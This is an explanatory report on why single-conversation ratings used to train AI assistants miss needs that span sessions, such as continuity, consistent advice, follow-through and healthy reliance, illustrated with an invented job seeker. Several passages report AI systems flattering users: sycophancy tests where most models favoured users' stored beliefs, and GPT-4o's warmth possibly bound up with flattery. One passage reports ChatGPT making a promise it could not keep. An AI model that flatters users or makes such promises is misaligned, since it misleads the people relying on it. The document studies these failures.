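# What raters of a single conversation cannot see about the needs of people who rely on AI assistants

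## How a rating of one conversation becomes a training signal

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn to continue text from an enormous number of examples. This first training makes a model fluent but doesn't make it do what people ask, so developers train it further. In much of this later training, a judge picks the better of two replies to the same request, and the model learns to write more replies like the one picked. When the judges are people, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers use it because nobody can write down a formula for a good reply. Lambert's textbook on the method, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the intuition that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

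Most of these judges are raters, people paid to compare or score an assistant's replies in other people's conversations. Some users return to the same assistant for weeks about the same illness or thesis, and part of what they need depends on how one session (one uninterrupted conversation) relates to the next. Whether a rating can reflect that need depends on what information the rater has and how the training process uses the rating.

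### From one pick to a trained assistant

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), published by NVIDIA, is one of the largest recent sets of human comparisons of AI answers. The researchers took prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT, had two different language models answer each one, and asked three to five raters which answer was better. Raters could call one answer slightly better, better or much better than the other, or reject both as invalid, and they explained their choice in a sentence or two. The researchers kept the three ratings that agreed most and discarded the comparison if those three still differed too much. This left about 40,000 comparisons, each with a number for which answer raters preferred and by how much.

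The next step is the reward model: a model trained on ratings to predict which reply people would prefer. Wang and colleagues took an existing language model and added a final layer that turns a prompt and one reply into a single score. The formula that connects scores to picks is much older than language models. Bradley and Terry published it in 1952, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives it in the form now common. If r_A and r_B are the scores of replies A and B, the probability that a rater prefers A is the logistic function of their difference:

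P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. That difference of 1 translates to a predicted chance of about 73% that a rater picks A. If the rater did pick A, training widens the gap between the scores slightly. If the rater picked B, training narrows the gap by nearly three times as much, because the prediction was further off. Over tens of thousands of comparisons, the scores settle where they best fit the raters' picks.

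Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%. A reply can score high or win the comparison without being good, and Lambert points out that the winner is often just the less bad of the two. The 73% could also mean either that every rater leans mildly towards A, or that about three in four firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B, and a single score cannot distinguish these cases.

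In the last step, the assistant is trained against the reward model. For each prompt, Wang and colleagues had it write four replies, scored them, and adjusted it to make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. No rater has to read these replies, which makes the method affordable. The assistant improved on two standard tests. Its score rose from 62.4 to 87.0 on Arena Hard, a test of 500 single-turn prompts, and from 8.29 to 9.24 on MT Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations. But like the ratings, both tests cover only single sessions, so an assistant that got worse at picking up where it left off last week would not have lost points on either.

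### On the rater's screen

Outsiders rarely see what raters are shown. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The NVIDIA instructions are therefore worth examining in some detail, though a company that buys data for its own assistant may well instruct its raters differently.

The rater reads a transcript of at most 2,000 words, followed by two candidates for the assistant's final turn. The rater marks each candidate out of five for correctness, coherence, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness, then ranks the pair, giving most weight to helpfulness and then to correctness. Raters may use a search engine to check facts but may not consult an AI tool.

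Wang and colleagues had other models rewrite the assistant's earlier turns to keep ChatGPT's text out of the dataset, so in a longer transcript the user may be responding to something the rater never reads. The researchers looked through about a hundred of these conversations and judged that unnatural ones were rare.

Raters must treat every conversation as self-contained: "the assistant cannot refer to any previous conversation with the same user". This is sensible for models without memory, because any memory they claimed of an earlier conversation would be made up. But the rule also makes it an error for a reply to take up a plan from an earlier session. Raters look for contradictions and unexplained changes of style only by comparing a reply with earlier turns in the same transcript.

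Raters must also flag, and leave unrated, any request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. One example in the instructions is a person asking what to do about feeling depressed or suicidal. A cautious data buyer has reasons for such a rule, but the ratings then leave out many of the conversations in which users have the most to lose.

Other projects give raters more information. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), a study of AI-written answers to search queries, raters saw reference notes and an analysis of the user's intent alongside the query and the candidate replies. The intent analysis was a guess by the model being trained, and raters could not ask the user what they meant.

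Raters also work quickly. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), sixteen raters compared pairs of long research reports and had to choose one from each pair. The guideline was ten to fifteen minutes per pair, and the researchers flagged any comparison that took less than three. Raters presumably spend less time on an ordinary chat reply.

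None of these screens has a field for the user's earlier conversations with the assistant, for earlier events in the user's life, or for what the user did after the session. If the advice is bad, someone other than the rater lives with the consequences.

Some of this distance may be worth keeping. Lambert mentions an open question, which he credits to the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the replies. The worry is sycophancy, because people judging answers to their own questions may reward the one that flatters them, which a stranger has less reason to do.

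### Who the raters are

The early public datasets, such as Anthropic's from 2022, used crowd workers or volunteers and had few quality controls. Quality controls have since become stricter. For Wang and colleagues, two vendors, Scale AI and Translated, recruited and managed more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. Raters of science questions needed a relevant degree, and raters of code needed experience as software engineers. For general questions, which had no such requirement, 57% of the raters were in the United States and 17% in Britain.

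Lambert describes how a developer buys this data from a vendor. They sign a contract, which is considered small at half a million dollars, and agree on a detailed document of instructions, priorities and corner cases. The data then arrives in weekly batches, typically over about six weeks, and the first batches are used largely for calibration.

Screening and calibration increase agreement among raters, which reaches 0.89 in the NVIDIA data on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers acknowledge that this figure is high partly because they had already removed outlying ratings and the comparisons with the most disagreement. The agreement shows that raters read the same transcript in the same way, but they could do so even if the transcript lacked information they needed.

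### How much of this still holds in 2026

Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still lists preference data used during reinforcement learning, so comparisons remain in use. But AI models now make many of them, so people supply only part of the signal. Lambert says the balance between human and AI judgements behind the latest models is unknown.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces how the rest of the signal changed. Until about 2023, developers mostly relied on overall verdicts of the kind described above. They then began using rewards that a program can check, which suit mathematics and code, where an answer is right or a test passes. Open-ended requests have no such check, so developers increasingly use rubrics for them, which are lists of criteria that a judge applies one by one. The judge is now often a language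 model, and the criteria may come from principles the developer has written.

Replacing human raters with AI judges and rubrics changes who judges and by what standard, but it changes much less about what is judged. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) describes these methods in one notation. A conventional reward model computes a score from a prompt and a reply. An AI judge takes the same two inputs. A rubric adds a criterion, for which the judge answers yes or no. The user's history is still missing from the inputs. Some rubrics also apply to intermediate steps of the work, but those steps all belong to a single task.

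The Bradley-Terry formula works with whatever information goes into the score, but reward models usually score one reply to one prompt because that is the data developers collect. Researchers have extended reward models to whole conversations and long sequences of actions, and some give the model a summary of the user. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* goes further by including the assistant's stored memories of the user as an input to the score. The users themselves are the judges in this study, but each judgement is still about a single reply.

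### Whether a pick reveals a preference

Everything so far assumes that a rater's choice means something. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, divide this assumption into three parts: people have preferences about replies, the rating task captures them, and combining the answers of people who disagree recovers the truth. Other researchers had already challenged the third part, arguing that disagreement can reflect a real difference in values. Ghafouri and colleagues challenge the first two.

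They argue that how well the assumption holds depends on the task, the content and the rater. It holds reasonably well when raters understand the criterion in the same way, have stable views and use an interface that doesn't distort those views. Many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse reply probably meet these conditions. The assumption is less reliable for judgements about values, harm or emotional support. Decades of survey research have found that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

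In PRISM, an existing dataset, some people scored the same exchange more than once. One of them gave a greeting and its routine answer 10 out of 100, then 50, then 100. Across 683 pairs of near-identical items scored by the same person, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in about 20% of pairs. The corresponding figure for a second dataset, PluriHarms, is 36%, but this is weaker evidence because four of the seven prompt pairs behind it differ in meaning, so different scores could be correct. Even on the three equivalent pairs, 17% of the ratings were more than 30 points apart.

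Averaging over many raters would remove errors of this sort only if they were random. In PluriHarms, the less consistent raters also judged prompts to be less harmful, by about 13 points on average, and averaging does not remove such a bias. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out the inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The choice of raters therefore matters, but the filtered verdicts aren't necessarily better, and the researchers leave open whether a reward model trained on them would improve.

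These are scores out of 100, and it is often easier to choose correctly between two concrete replies. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a small test of such choices. Ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their first answers, and picked the same reply in 51 of them (68%). They stuck with their choice 74% of the time when they had first called one reply much better, but only 59% of the time when they had called it slightly better, not far from the 50% expected by chance. The sample is very small, but these people were judging replies to their own questions, which suggests that knowing the user's situation firsthand does not guarantee consistent judgments.

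Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that developers build such repeats into their datasets, and even a small number would expose raters who judge inconsistently. The researchers acknowledge that repeats don't catch a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant something else. Repeats also miss a rater who reaches the same verdict twice from the same incomplete transcript.

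## Continuity, consistency and follow-through: needs that exist only across sessions

If an assistant miscalculates a mortgage payment, a rater can redo the sum and mark the reply down without knowing anything about the borrower. Other failures show up only when someone compares several sessions. These failures come from unmet cross-session needs, which are needs that can go unmet even when every session, read alone, looks good.

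In *Long-term Measurements*, for example, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that when a user mentions depressive thoughts, a trend across sessions gives a fuller picture of the risk than a single session. An assistant could answer each remark kindly and sensibly and still miss that the remarks were getting darker. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) raise the related concern that an assistant trained to please people in brief interactions may not serve them well over longer use.

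The test is about what could happen, so a cross-session need can still leave traces in one session. For example, a rater can see the failure when a user writes "I told you this last week." A need can also pass the test without being important, as with a user who never wants to hear the same joke twice.

### Six weeks of good replies

Marta, an invented user, is a bookkeeper with rheumatoid arthritis who has just lost her job. Every Sunday evening she takes a medicine that leaves her exhausted on Mondays. Once a week she talks to an assistant that can remember earlier sessions.

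- In week 1 she explains all of this and asks for a plan. The assistant draws up a realistic one and offers to go through the results with her at the end of the month.
- In week 2 she asks whether to mention her arthritis when she applies. The assistant recommends telling employers early, so that they can make adjustments from the start. She does this in her next three applications.
- In week 3 she pastes in her CV, and the assistant tightens it.
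- In week 4 an employer offers her an interview on Monday or Thursday. The assistant recommends Monday, because she will have the whole weekend to prepare.
- In week 5 she reaches an optional question about health on an application form. The assistant recommends leaving it blank and raising the subject after an offer, when she has more bargaining power.
- In week 6 she asks for a cover letter, and the assistant writes an excellent one.

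Suppose that each week a different rater compares the assistant's reply with an alternative and prefers it. All of these raters could be careful. A free weekend is a decent reason to choose Monday, a career adviser could defend either answer about disclosure, and the cover letter is just what Marta asked for. But she had her interview on the worst day of her week. She followed changing advice about whether to disclose her illness, telling some employers and not another, and doesn't know why the advice changed. The month has ended, and the assistant has not mentioned the results.

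Each reply needed only a small repair. In week 4, the assistant had to pick Thursday. In week 5, it had to say that it had advised otherwise before and explain why this case was different. In week 6, it had to ask how the interview went. A rater who hasn't seen the earlier weeks could easily mark down all three repaired replies, since the preference for Thursday would look arbitrary and the question about an interview would look like a mistake. Under NVIDIA's instructions to raters, which rule out references to earlier conversations, the repaired replies in weeks 5 and 6 would be outright errors.

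### Three kinds of continuity in health care

Health researchers have studied continuity for decades, because a patient with a chronic illness may see a dozen clinicians who each know only part of the story. Researchers still widely use the definition that Haggerty and colleagues published in the BMJ in 2003. *Factors affecting the experience of joined-up, continuous primary care* gives it as the degree to which a patient experiences separate healthcare events as "coherent and connected" and as consistent with their medical needs and personal context. Because this definition depends on the patient's experience, a complete set of records does not provide continuity if nobody reads them.

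Haggerty and colleagues divide continuity into informational, management and relational continuity. The review *Continuity of Care Across Hospital-to-Community Transitions* describes informational continuity as using information about past events, circumstances and preferences to make present care appropriate. Marta's Monday interview is a failure of informational continuity. Management continuity is a coherent approach to a health condition that still responds to the patient's changing needs. The unexplained reversal about disclosure breaks something similar. Relational continuity is an ongoing relationship between the patient and one or more providers.

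*Investigating the impact of primary care networks on continuity of care*, a study of English general practice, cites evidence that relational continuity makes informational and management continuity easier, and that trust in a familiar doctor can help patients disclose problems. A doctor who has known someone for ten years remembers much of their history. With an AI assistant, a user can have continuity of information without continuity of relationship, or the reverse. A company can replace the model overnight and pass all the stored notes to its successor, which keeps the information but changes the assistant's manner. It can also offer the same model every week with no notes.

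For assistants, it is therefore clearer to use "continuity" only for taking account of what the assistant learned and agreed to in earlier sessions, which is close to informational continuity. "Consistency" then refers to steadiness of advice and manner.

*Provider connectedness and communication patterns* reports that patients often assume continuity until they run into a gap. Marta presumably does the same. She explained her Mondays once, so she has no reason to repeat herself in week 4, and she may assume the recommendation already allows for them. An assistant with no memory might have been safer here, if she knew it had none.

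### Storing a fact and using it

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how current assistants usually remember. The system extracts short statements about the user, such as "is vegetarian", from past conversations and places them as text before the next one, so the model reads them along with the new request. Other designs keep a larger store and search it for whatever seems relevant.

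Information can be lost before it reaches an assistant's long-term memory. *DyadMem* (2026), a benchmark of how AI agents work with users over time, sets rules for what belongs in that memory. Apart from records of particular episodes, an item must come directly from the user or have the user's explicit confirmation. It must also concern the right person, be likely to change later answers and be hard to find elsewhere. "I'm exhausted every Monday" would qualify, but one-off emotions and complaints are left out by default. These rules are a sensible way to avoid clutter, but if a user mentions being tired once in each of six sessions, the memory could contain no record of a pattern that would matter to her doctor.

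Even when an assistant stores information, it may never retrieve it. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) reports that on LongMemEval, a standard memory test, 54% of the memories needed for an answer were never retrieved. A user who opened the list of stored memories would still find them there and could reasonably conclude that the assistant had not forgotten. The user also never sees the answer the assistant would have given with the missing memory, so nothing prompts a correction.

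### What tests of memory measure

LongMemEval contains 500 questions, each with its own chat history of about 48 sessions, according to *Back to Basics* (2026). Some questions ask for a detail from one session. Others require the system to combine several sessions, work out the order of events or notice that the user has since corrected a fact.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?*, used it to compare six systems that build summaries or notes with a simpler method that searches the raw transcripts and gives the best matches to a language model. The simpler method answered 78.0% of questions correctly, compared with 64.0% for the best of the six memory systems. On BEAM-100K, a second test with 400 questions about 20 long conversations, the top score was 56.2%. Giving the model the whole history, up to a limit of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments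 in which models read text), produced scores of only 22.2% and 24.4% on the two tests. The small open model that wrote the answers often failed to use the history it was given, though the largest current models would probably do better.

The scores also depend heavily on the kind of question. When retrieved text was limited to 1,000 tokens, the best search method answered 98.4% of questions about something the user had said in a single session, but only 74.4% of questions that drew on several sessions. Marta's Mondays are an easy case because they are one fact from one session. A question about whether her health had worsened since the search began would be much harder.

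*From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) argues that most existing tests mostly cover easy cases. It found that 85% of LongMemEval's questions, and 94% of those in the older LoCoMo, need evidence from at most two earlier sessions. A test can also require many sessions and still ignore forgetting. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) compares four benchmarks on these features, and none covers both. More recent tests have begun to fill the gap. *MemOps* (2026) tests whether a system can detect and carry out separate operations on its memories, and Uddin and colleagues built Memora around facts that change.

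Memora simulates ten users with preferences, activities and goals over a week, a month or a quarter. The simulation adds facts, updates them and deletes them, so the researchers know exactly what is true of each user at any point. The questions ask a system to remember something, to reason from several facts or to recommend something that fits the user's current tastes. Each question comes with a list of facts that the answer should contain and, where relevant, outdated facts that it should leave out. The score combines the two:

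score = max(0, P − λ(1 − F))

P is the share of required facts that appear in the answer, F is the share of outdated facts that the answer correctly omits, and λ is the number of outdated facts divided by the total number of required and outdated facts. Suppose Marta first wanted part-time work and later decided on a full-time remote job. An answer should contain three current facts about her search and omit her old wish for part-time work. If it contains all three but also suggests part-time jobs, P is 1, F is 0 and λ is 1/4, so the score is 0.75, whereas checking only for the required facts would give it full marks.

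The table shows some of the scores, out of 100, for the weekly and quarterly histories. The first three rows are general models, without extended reasoning, that read as much of the history as would fit. The last two are memory systems that store and retrieve facts for a smaller model, GPT-4o mini.

| System | Remembering, week → quarter | Recommending, week → quarter | Reasoning, week → quarter |
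|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.3 → 23.4 | 54.8 → 53.4 | 4.7 → 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27.5 → 21.3 | 43.6 → 44.0 | 6.7 → 5.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 20.4 → 17.3 | 45.1 → 52.6 | 6.7 → 4.0 |
| LangMem | 71.2 → 39.1 | 48.9 → 33.9 | 30.0 → 11.0 |
| MemoBase | 43.6 → 15.2 | 68.9 → 45.6 | 18.0 → 1.0 |

Dedicated memory helped most with simple recall, but the benefit shrank as the history grew. Dedicated memory also brought back more outdated information. On three tasks worth 300 points in total, the memory systems' average penalty for outdated facts rose from 18.2 points with a week of history to 29.5 with three months. Uddin and colleagues read 25 failed recommendations by the best system and found that 16 came from an outdated preference. One simulated user had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction, but the system suggested a historical biography.

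These numbers are lower than most users would expect from their own experience, partly because the general models have since had successors. The simulated users also talk to the assistant unusually often, averaging 155 sessions per person in the "weekly" history, or about 22 a day. Any of these models could easily read Marta's six sessions at once. Uddin and colleagues reply that the simulation is the easier case, because real users contradict themselves and change their minds without saying so. The simulation seems harder than real use in its number of sessions and easier in how consistent its users are.

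A larger gap is that most of the questions make it obvious that the answer lies in the past. In week 4, Marta asked only whether to take Monday or Thursday, and the assistant had to realise on its own that something from week 1 mattered. Some of the tests' questions are like hers, including Memora's recommendations and the 30 of LongMemEval's 500 questions that check whether an answer fits a preference the user mentioned earlier. But Memora leaves out social relationships, and neither test records whether a real user felt understood or ended up better off.

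One trial gives some reason to doubt that users value continuity as much as this work assumes. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received a growing summary of the earlier sessions, a second group's received a summary of an intake survey, and the control group's started afresh each day. Repeated use did more than either kind of personalisation to change how close people felt to the chatbot and how useful and competent they found it. However, the researchers set a new topic every day, so participants had little to continue from one session to the next. The trial is therefore better evidence about whether memory makes a chatbot more appealing than about whether it helps someone through a six-week job search.

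### When the user needs the assistant to forget

Better memory can also make an assistant worse. *Before Bringing It Up* (Guo, He and Quan, 2026) reports interviews with 14 users of AI companions and similar products, eight of them specifically about memory. One user was happily singing karaoke when her companion asked whether she was okay, because she had been low two days before. Another wanted something iced on a hot day and got a reminder not to drink anything cold. That user also described a companion returning to the details of a painful experience after the user had repeatedly tried to move on. A third had opened a new conversation to keep a personal problem out of a new task.

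The memories in these cases were mostly accurate, but the companions raised them at the wrong moment, which a test of recall could count as a success. The same group also complained about too little memory. They liked it when a companion returned to a shared topic without announcing that it remembered, as in "Has the jasmine batch you made last time dried yet?" Eight people are too few to show how common any of these wishes are, but a simple rule of remembering more or less won't satisfy even a group this small.

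Pulipaka and colleagues tested whether 18 models misuse what they remember about a user. In half of the 400 problem cases, the model had to keep memories from one part of the user's life out of its answer to an unrelated question. In the other half, which tested sycophancy, the user asked a neutral question and the model had to answer it without favouring the user's stored beliefs. For example, if Marta had once said that nobody hires people with arthritis, that belief shouldn't skew the answer to a later question about employment rates. The median failure rate was 53% in the cases with unrelated memories and 97% in the sycophancy cases.

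Those rates show that the weakness is widespread among models, but they are a poor guide to how often a user would meet it. The researchers ran an automated search for cases that made models fail and kept the ones that also made models outside the search fail. They included another 100 cases in which the model should use a memory, so that a model couldn't do well on every set by ignoring memory altogether. GPT-5.2 had the fewest failures on the two problem sets, while Claude Opus 4.5 did best where memory was useful. Performance on one kind of case only weakly predicted performance on the other.

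The hardest case is a user who wants a subject closed. Suppose Marta finds a job and tells the assistant to stop bringing up her illness. If the assistant deletes everything on the subject, it may accidentally bring it up again by asking why she never books anything on Mondays. If it keeps the information, it can avoid Mondays without saying why, but it still stores something she may have wanted deleted. Guo and colleagues separate permission to keep information, permission to use it in a given context and permission to mention it. Marta may have withdrawn only the last of these. The assistant could ask her, but that would raise the subject again. One of the interviewees wanted the companion to ask before it used a memory, while others cared more about being able to inspect, correct and delete what it had stored.

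Guo and colleagues used the interviews to write instructions for models. For each stored item, the model checks whether it is still valid, whether the user permits its use, whether it adds anything, why it belongs in the conversation now and how far to take it. The model then ignores the item, uses it without mentioning it, mentions it or asks the user first. Across 400 pairs of replies, two AI judges preferred the replies written with these instructions by net margins of 15 and 23 percentage points, though the advantage was unclear for the GPT and Claude models. No users judged the replies, and Guo and colleagues don't claim that users would prefer them. A stranger would struggle to judge them anyway, because a reply that tactfully avoids Marta's illness can be identical to one from an assistant that has forgotten it.

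### Consistency without rigidity

Users like Marta need an assistant to keep the same standards and to change its advice only for a reason. Always giving the same answer doesn't guarantee that. The advice in week 5 may have been right, since an optional question on a form differs from a conversation with an employer. But Marta couldn't tell whether the assistant had considered that difference or had answered a close question differently by chance. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different advice on different days even when nothing in the user's life has changed.

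The opposite failure is rigidity. If Marta's doctor changes her medicine and her Mondays improve, an assistant that keeps steering her towards Thursdays is acting on outdated information. The reminder about cold drinks was a small case of this. Under Haggerty's definition of management continuity, an approach must be responsive as well as coherent.

The largest breaks in consistency happen when developers replace the model behind an assistant. Every user then gets a different manner and somewhat different judgement at once. Users complain about the change itself, even though each of the new model's replies may be at least as good as the old model's, and a rater comparing the two blind might prefer the new one.

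Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues studied two such changes in a paper for Nature Human Behaviour, which Boles (2026) describes in *Chatbot attachment issues* for the Harvard Gazette. In February 2023 the companionship app Replika abruptly removed erotic roleplay after the Italian data protection authority raised concerns about minors. In August 2025 OpenAI moved ChatGPT to GPT-5, which was reportedly colder and less sycophantic. The researchers collected 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products and classified the mood of posts from the 30 days before and after each update. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT.

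Posts expressing sadness and anger about a loss also became more common. Users wrote that their chatbot felt "gone" or had become "someone else". Of the posts about losing an attachment, roughly 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

De Freitas points out that these are markers in language, not clinical assessments, and that people who choose to post on Reddit are more likely to be heavy users. The percentages also describe posts rather than users. If an update drives unhappy users to the forum and contented ones have nothing to report, the negative share rises even though most people's feelings haven't changed. Some of the anger may be about losing a feature people had paid for. These limits don't make the reaction unreal, but they mean the jump from 13% to 38% is not an estimate of how many Replika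 users suffered.

A separate study looked at people who protested under the hashtag #Keep4o after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, the model that many of them had grown used to. The Decoder's *new research suggests ai model updates are now significant social events* reports that Huiqian Lai at Syracuse University analysed 1,482 of their posts and found expressions of loss that resembled grief for a friend. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option and later scheduled its final shutdown for 13 February 2026. Posts from a protest campaign are even less representative of typical users than posts on a general forum, but they show what the change meant to the people who minded it most.

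Some users try to keep their assistant consistent themselves. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) found that people write instructions telling the assistant how to behave, or move their companion to another company's model, when an update disrupts it. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) studied online communities of companion users and reports that no platform has deliberately designed how a relationship with a companion should end. It recommends advance notice, a gradual wind-down and readable exports of past chats.

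Advance notice would probably help, but it may not be enough. OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 beforehand, and the reaction was still strong, though smaller than the reaction to Replika's change. This comparison is loose because the products and the changes were so different. Developers can still have good reason to change a model. Much of what users missed in GPT-4o was its warmth, and if that warmth came with flattery, keeping it would have preserved a fault. Whether those users were better or worse off after the change depends partly on whether their attachment had been good for them. A developer that changes an assistant's standards for a good reason should still tell the people who rely on it that its advice or manner has changed, and why, as Marta should have been told in week 5.

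### Keeping a promise and asking how it went

Follow-through requires an assistant to do what it says it will do and to find out what came of its advice. Marta's assistant let the end of the month pass without doing what it had said it would, and it never asked about the interview.

To keep a promise, an assistant has to act at the right time without being asked, which takes more than memory. To keep its offer to go through the results at the end of the month, the assistant needed software that would record the offer, notice the date, and either start a conversation or raise the matter the next time Marta appeared. A model can make such an offer whether or not that software exists. Memora includes questions about to-do items, but those questions prompt the system to recall the items, so they don't test whether it would act unprompted.

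AI assistants sometimes make promises they have no means of keeping. OPB's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026), a report from an American public broadcaster, describes how ChatGPT told a woman named Small that she would meet a soulmate from her past lives at a nature preserve on the Californian coast, just before sunset on 27 April. The chatbot had no way to bring anyone there. This is an extreme case, but an assistant that cannot start a conversation also cannot keep a promise like "I'll check in with you on Friday."

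A promise the assistant can't keep is the failure of follow-through that a rater is most likely to catch. A rater who knows what the assistant can do will recognize the problem in a single session. A rater who doesn't know may well prefer the reply with the promise, because it sounds more caring than "I can't contact you, so set yourself a reminder". If the assistant could have kept the promise but didn't, the session where it made the promise contains no fault.

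People act on the advice AI gives them, so it matters to find out what came of it. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports a trial, run largely from the UK AI Security Institute, with a representative British sample of 2,302 people. Most spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about a health, career or relationship problem. The researchers varied whether the model had safety instructions, whether it gave concrete or general advice, and whether it could see personal information the participant had provided. A control group talked to the chatbot about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants came back and reported what they had done.

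Among those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice. In the hobby group, where chatbots also gave suggestions, 59.5% said the same. Access to personal information raised the figure for personal problems slightly, from 73.6% to 77.7%. People were not noticeably more cautious when more was at stake. More than 60% still reported following advice that an automated grader had rated as high-stakes.

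People who discussed a problem with the chatbot ended up no better off than those who chatted about hobbies. Immediately afterwards, they scored slightly lower on a combined measure of well-being, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Those whose chatbot had their personal information did a little better than those whose chatbot lacked it, but no better than the hobby group. Similar proportions of each group got markedly worse on brief screening questions for depression and anxiety.

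The trial has limits that matter for users like Marta. It tested one conversation with one model, the participants were not in crisis, and a filter removed potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them. Participants also reported for themselves whether they had followed the advice, and some may have said yes because it seemed to be the expected answer.

The most useful finding for follow-through comes from asking participants at the end whether the advice they followed had made them feel better. People who had followed advice rated it about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who hadn't, but the gap was just as large in the hobby group. People who act on suggestions may be more motivated, or more inclined to report improvement. So if an assistant asks "Did that help?" and the user says yes, it learns much more about the user's satisfaction than about whether the advice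 was good. A question about events is more informative. If the assistant had asked Marta how the interview went, she could have said that she was too tired to think, and it could have recommended a different day next time.

Even a measured change can be hard to interpret. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a trial, run first with students and then with a national online sample, in which people spent four days reflecting on their careers. Some did the exercises in conversation with a GPT-4o agent, and others wrote in a plain journaling interface. Those who used the agent ended the programme less committed to their career plans. They may have lost direction, or thought harder about plans that didn't suit them. To find out which, researchers would have to talk with each person about what the plan had been and what happened to it.

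Not everyone wants that conversation. One of the companion users Guo and colleagues interviewed talked to the app every day but had switched off its unprompted messages. Marta may not want to hear any more about an interview that went badly. An assistant can respect this by waiting until she returns, asking once in a way she can easily decline, and remembering if she declines.

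## Healthy and unhealthy reliance

If an assistant remembers Marta's Mondays, tells her why its advice has changed, and asks about her interviews, she will come to count on it. That could be good for her, or it could leave her worse at looking for work. A rater who read only her latest session couldn't tell which, because in both cases she asks for a cover letter and gets a good one.

Studies of reliance on AI are hard to compare because researchers use the same words for different things. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of what it calls problematic AI use. Some authors treated dependence and addiction as synonyms, others equated dependence with overreliance, and several defined neither. One study was presented as being about reliance but dealt with emotional bonds, and another used "problematic use" to mean plagiarism and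 cheating. Two percentages for "AI dependence" may therefore measure very different things.

### Telling the terms apart

The table gives a working definition for six of these terms and the evidence that would establish each. The periods are rough because the field has no agreed definitions or durations.

| Term | Meaning | Evidence that would establish it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent use | The person uses the assistant often or for long stretches | Logs of sessions and minutes | Two or three weeks |
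| Justified trust | The person accepts answers about as readily as their accuracy warrants | Checks of the answers against the facts, and a user who is warier where the assistant errs more | Long enough to collect many checkable answers, and again after each change of model |
| Reliance | The person would lose something that matters to them if the assistant failed or changed | What the person does, and fails to do, during an interruption | Weeks of use, then some days without |
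| Emotional dependence | The person needs the assistant to cope with their feelings | Distress in its absence that other people or activities don't relieve | Several weeks, with more than one absence |
| Attachment | The person has a bond with this particular assistant like the bond with a parent or partner | Seeking it out, missing it, feeling safe with it, and attempting more elsewhere because of it | Months, ideally including a switch to an equally capable assistant |
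| Addiction | The person has lost control over use that does them serious harm | Failed attempts to cut down, and continued use despite damage to health, work or family | Many months |

Frequency of use is the easiest of these to measure but explains the least. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that people who use an assistant equally often may be enjoying a casual chat, looking for a little extra reassurance or depending on it to manage distress. Frequency also doesn't show whether their trust is justified. Someone who consults an assistant fifty times a day may be right to trust it on spelling but not on drug doses.

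Reliance is hard to see while the service is available. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, both the company and some users discovered how much those users had relied on it.

Attachment is narrower than fondness. *AI in Psychotherapy* takes its definition of attachment from John Bowlby, the British psychiatrist who developed attachment theory. A person who is attached to someone seeks to be near them, is distressed by separation, feels safe in their presence and uses them as a secure base from which to explore. A user who opens the app every evening and misses it during an outage has shown only the first two of these signs.

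In *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, Treuer and Incze (2026) propose treating intensive chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction, meaning one that doesn't involve a drug. They argue that such use may contribute to psychiatric breakdown and, rarely, psychotic symptoms in vulnerable people. Their paper is a viewpoint that draws on early clinical observations and does not establish how often this happens.

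### Three standards and three people

Of these terms, only addiction implies that something is wrong. People who call reliance unhealthy usually appeal to one of three standards: the person functions worse, the assistant displaces people or skills, or the person would reject the reliance if they thought it over. Each standard works well for some users and badly for others. In three invented cases, a blind woman has an assistant describe images to her all day, from her post to the dial on the oven; a widower talks to one every night before bed; and a student who used to start her essays alone now always asks for an outline first.

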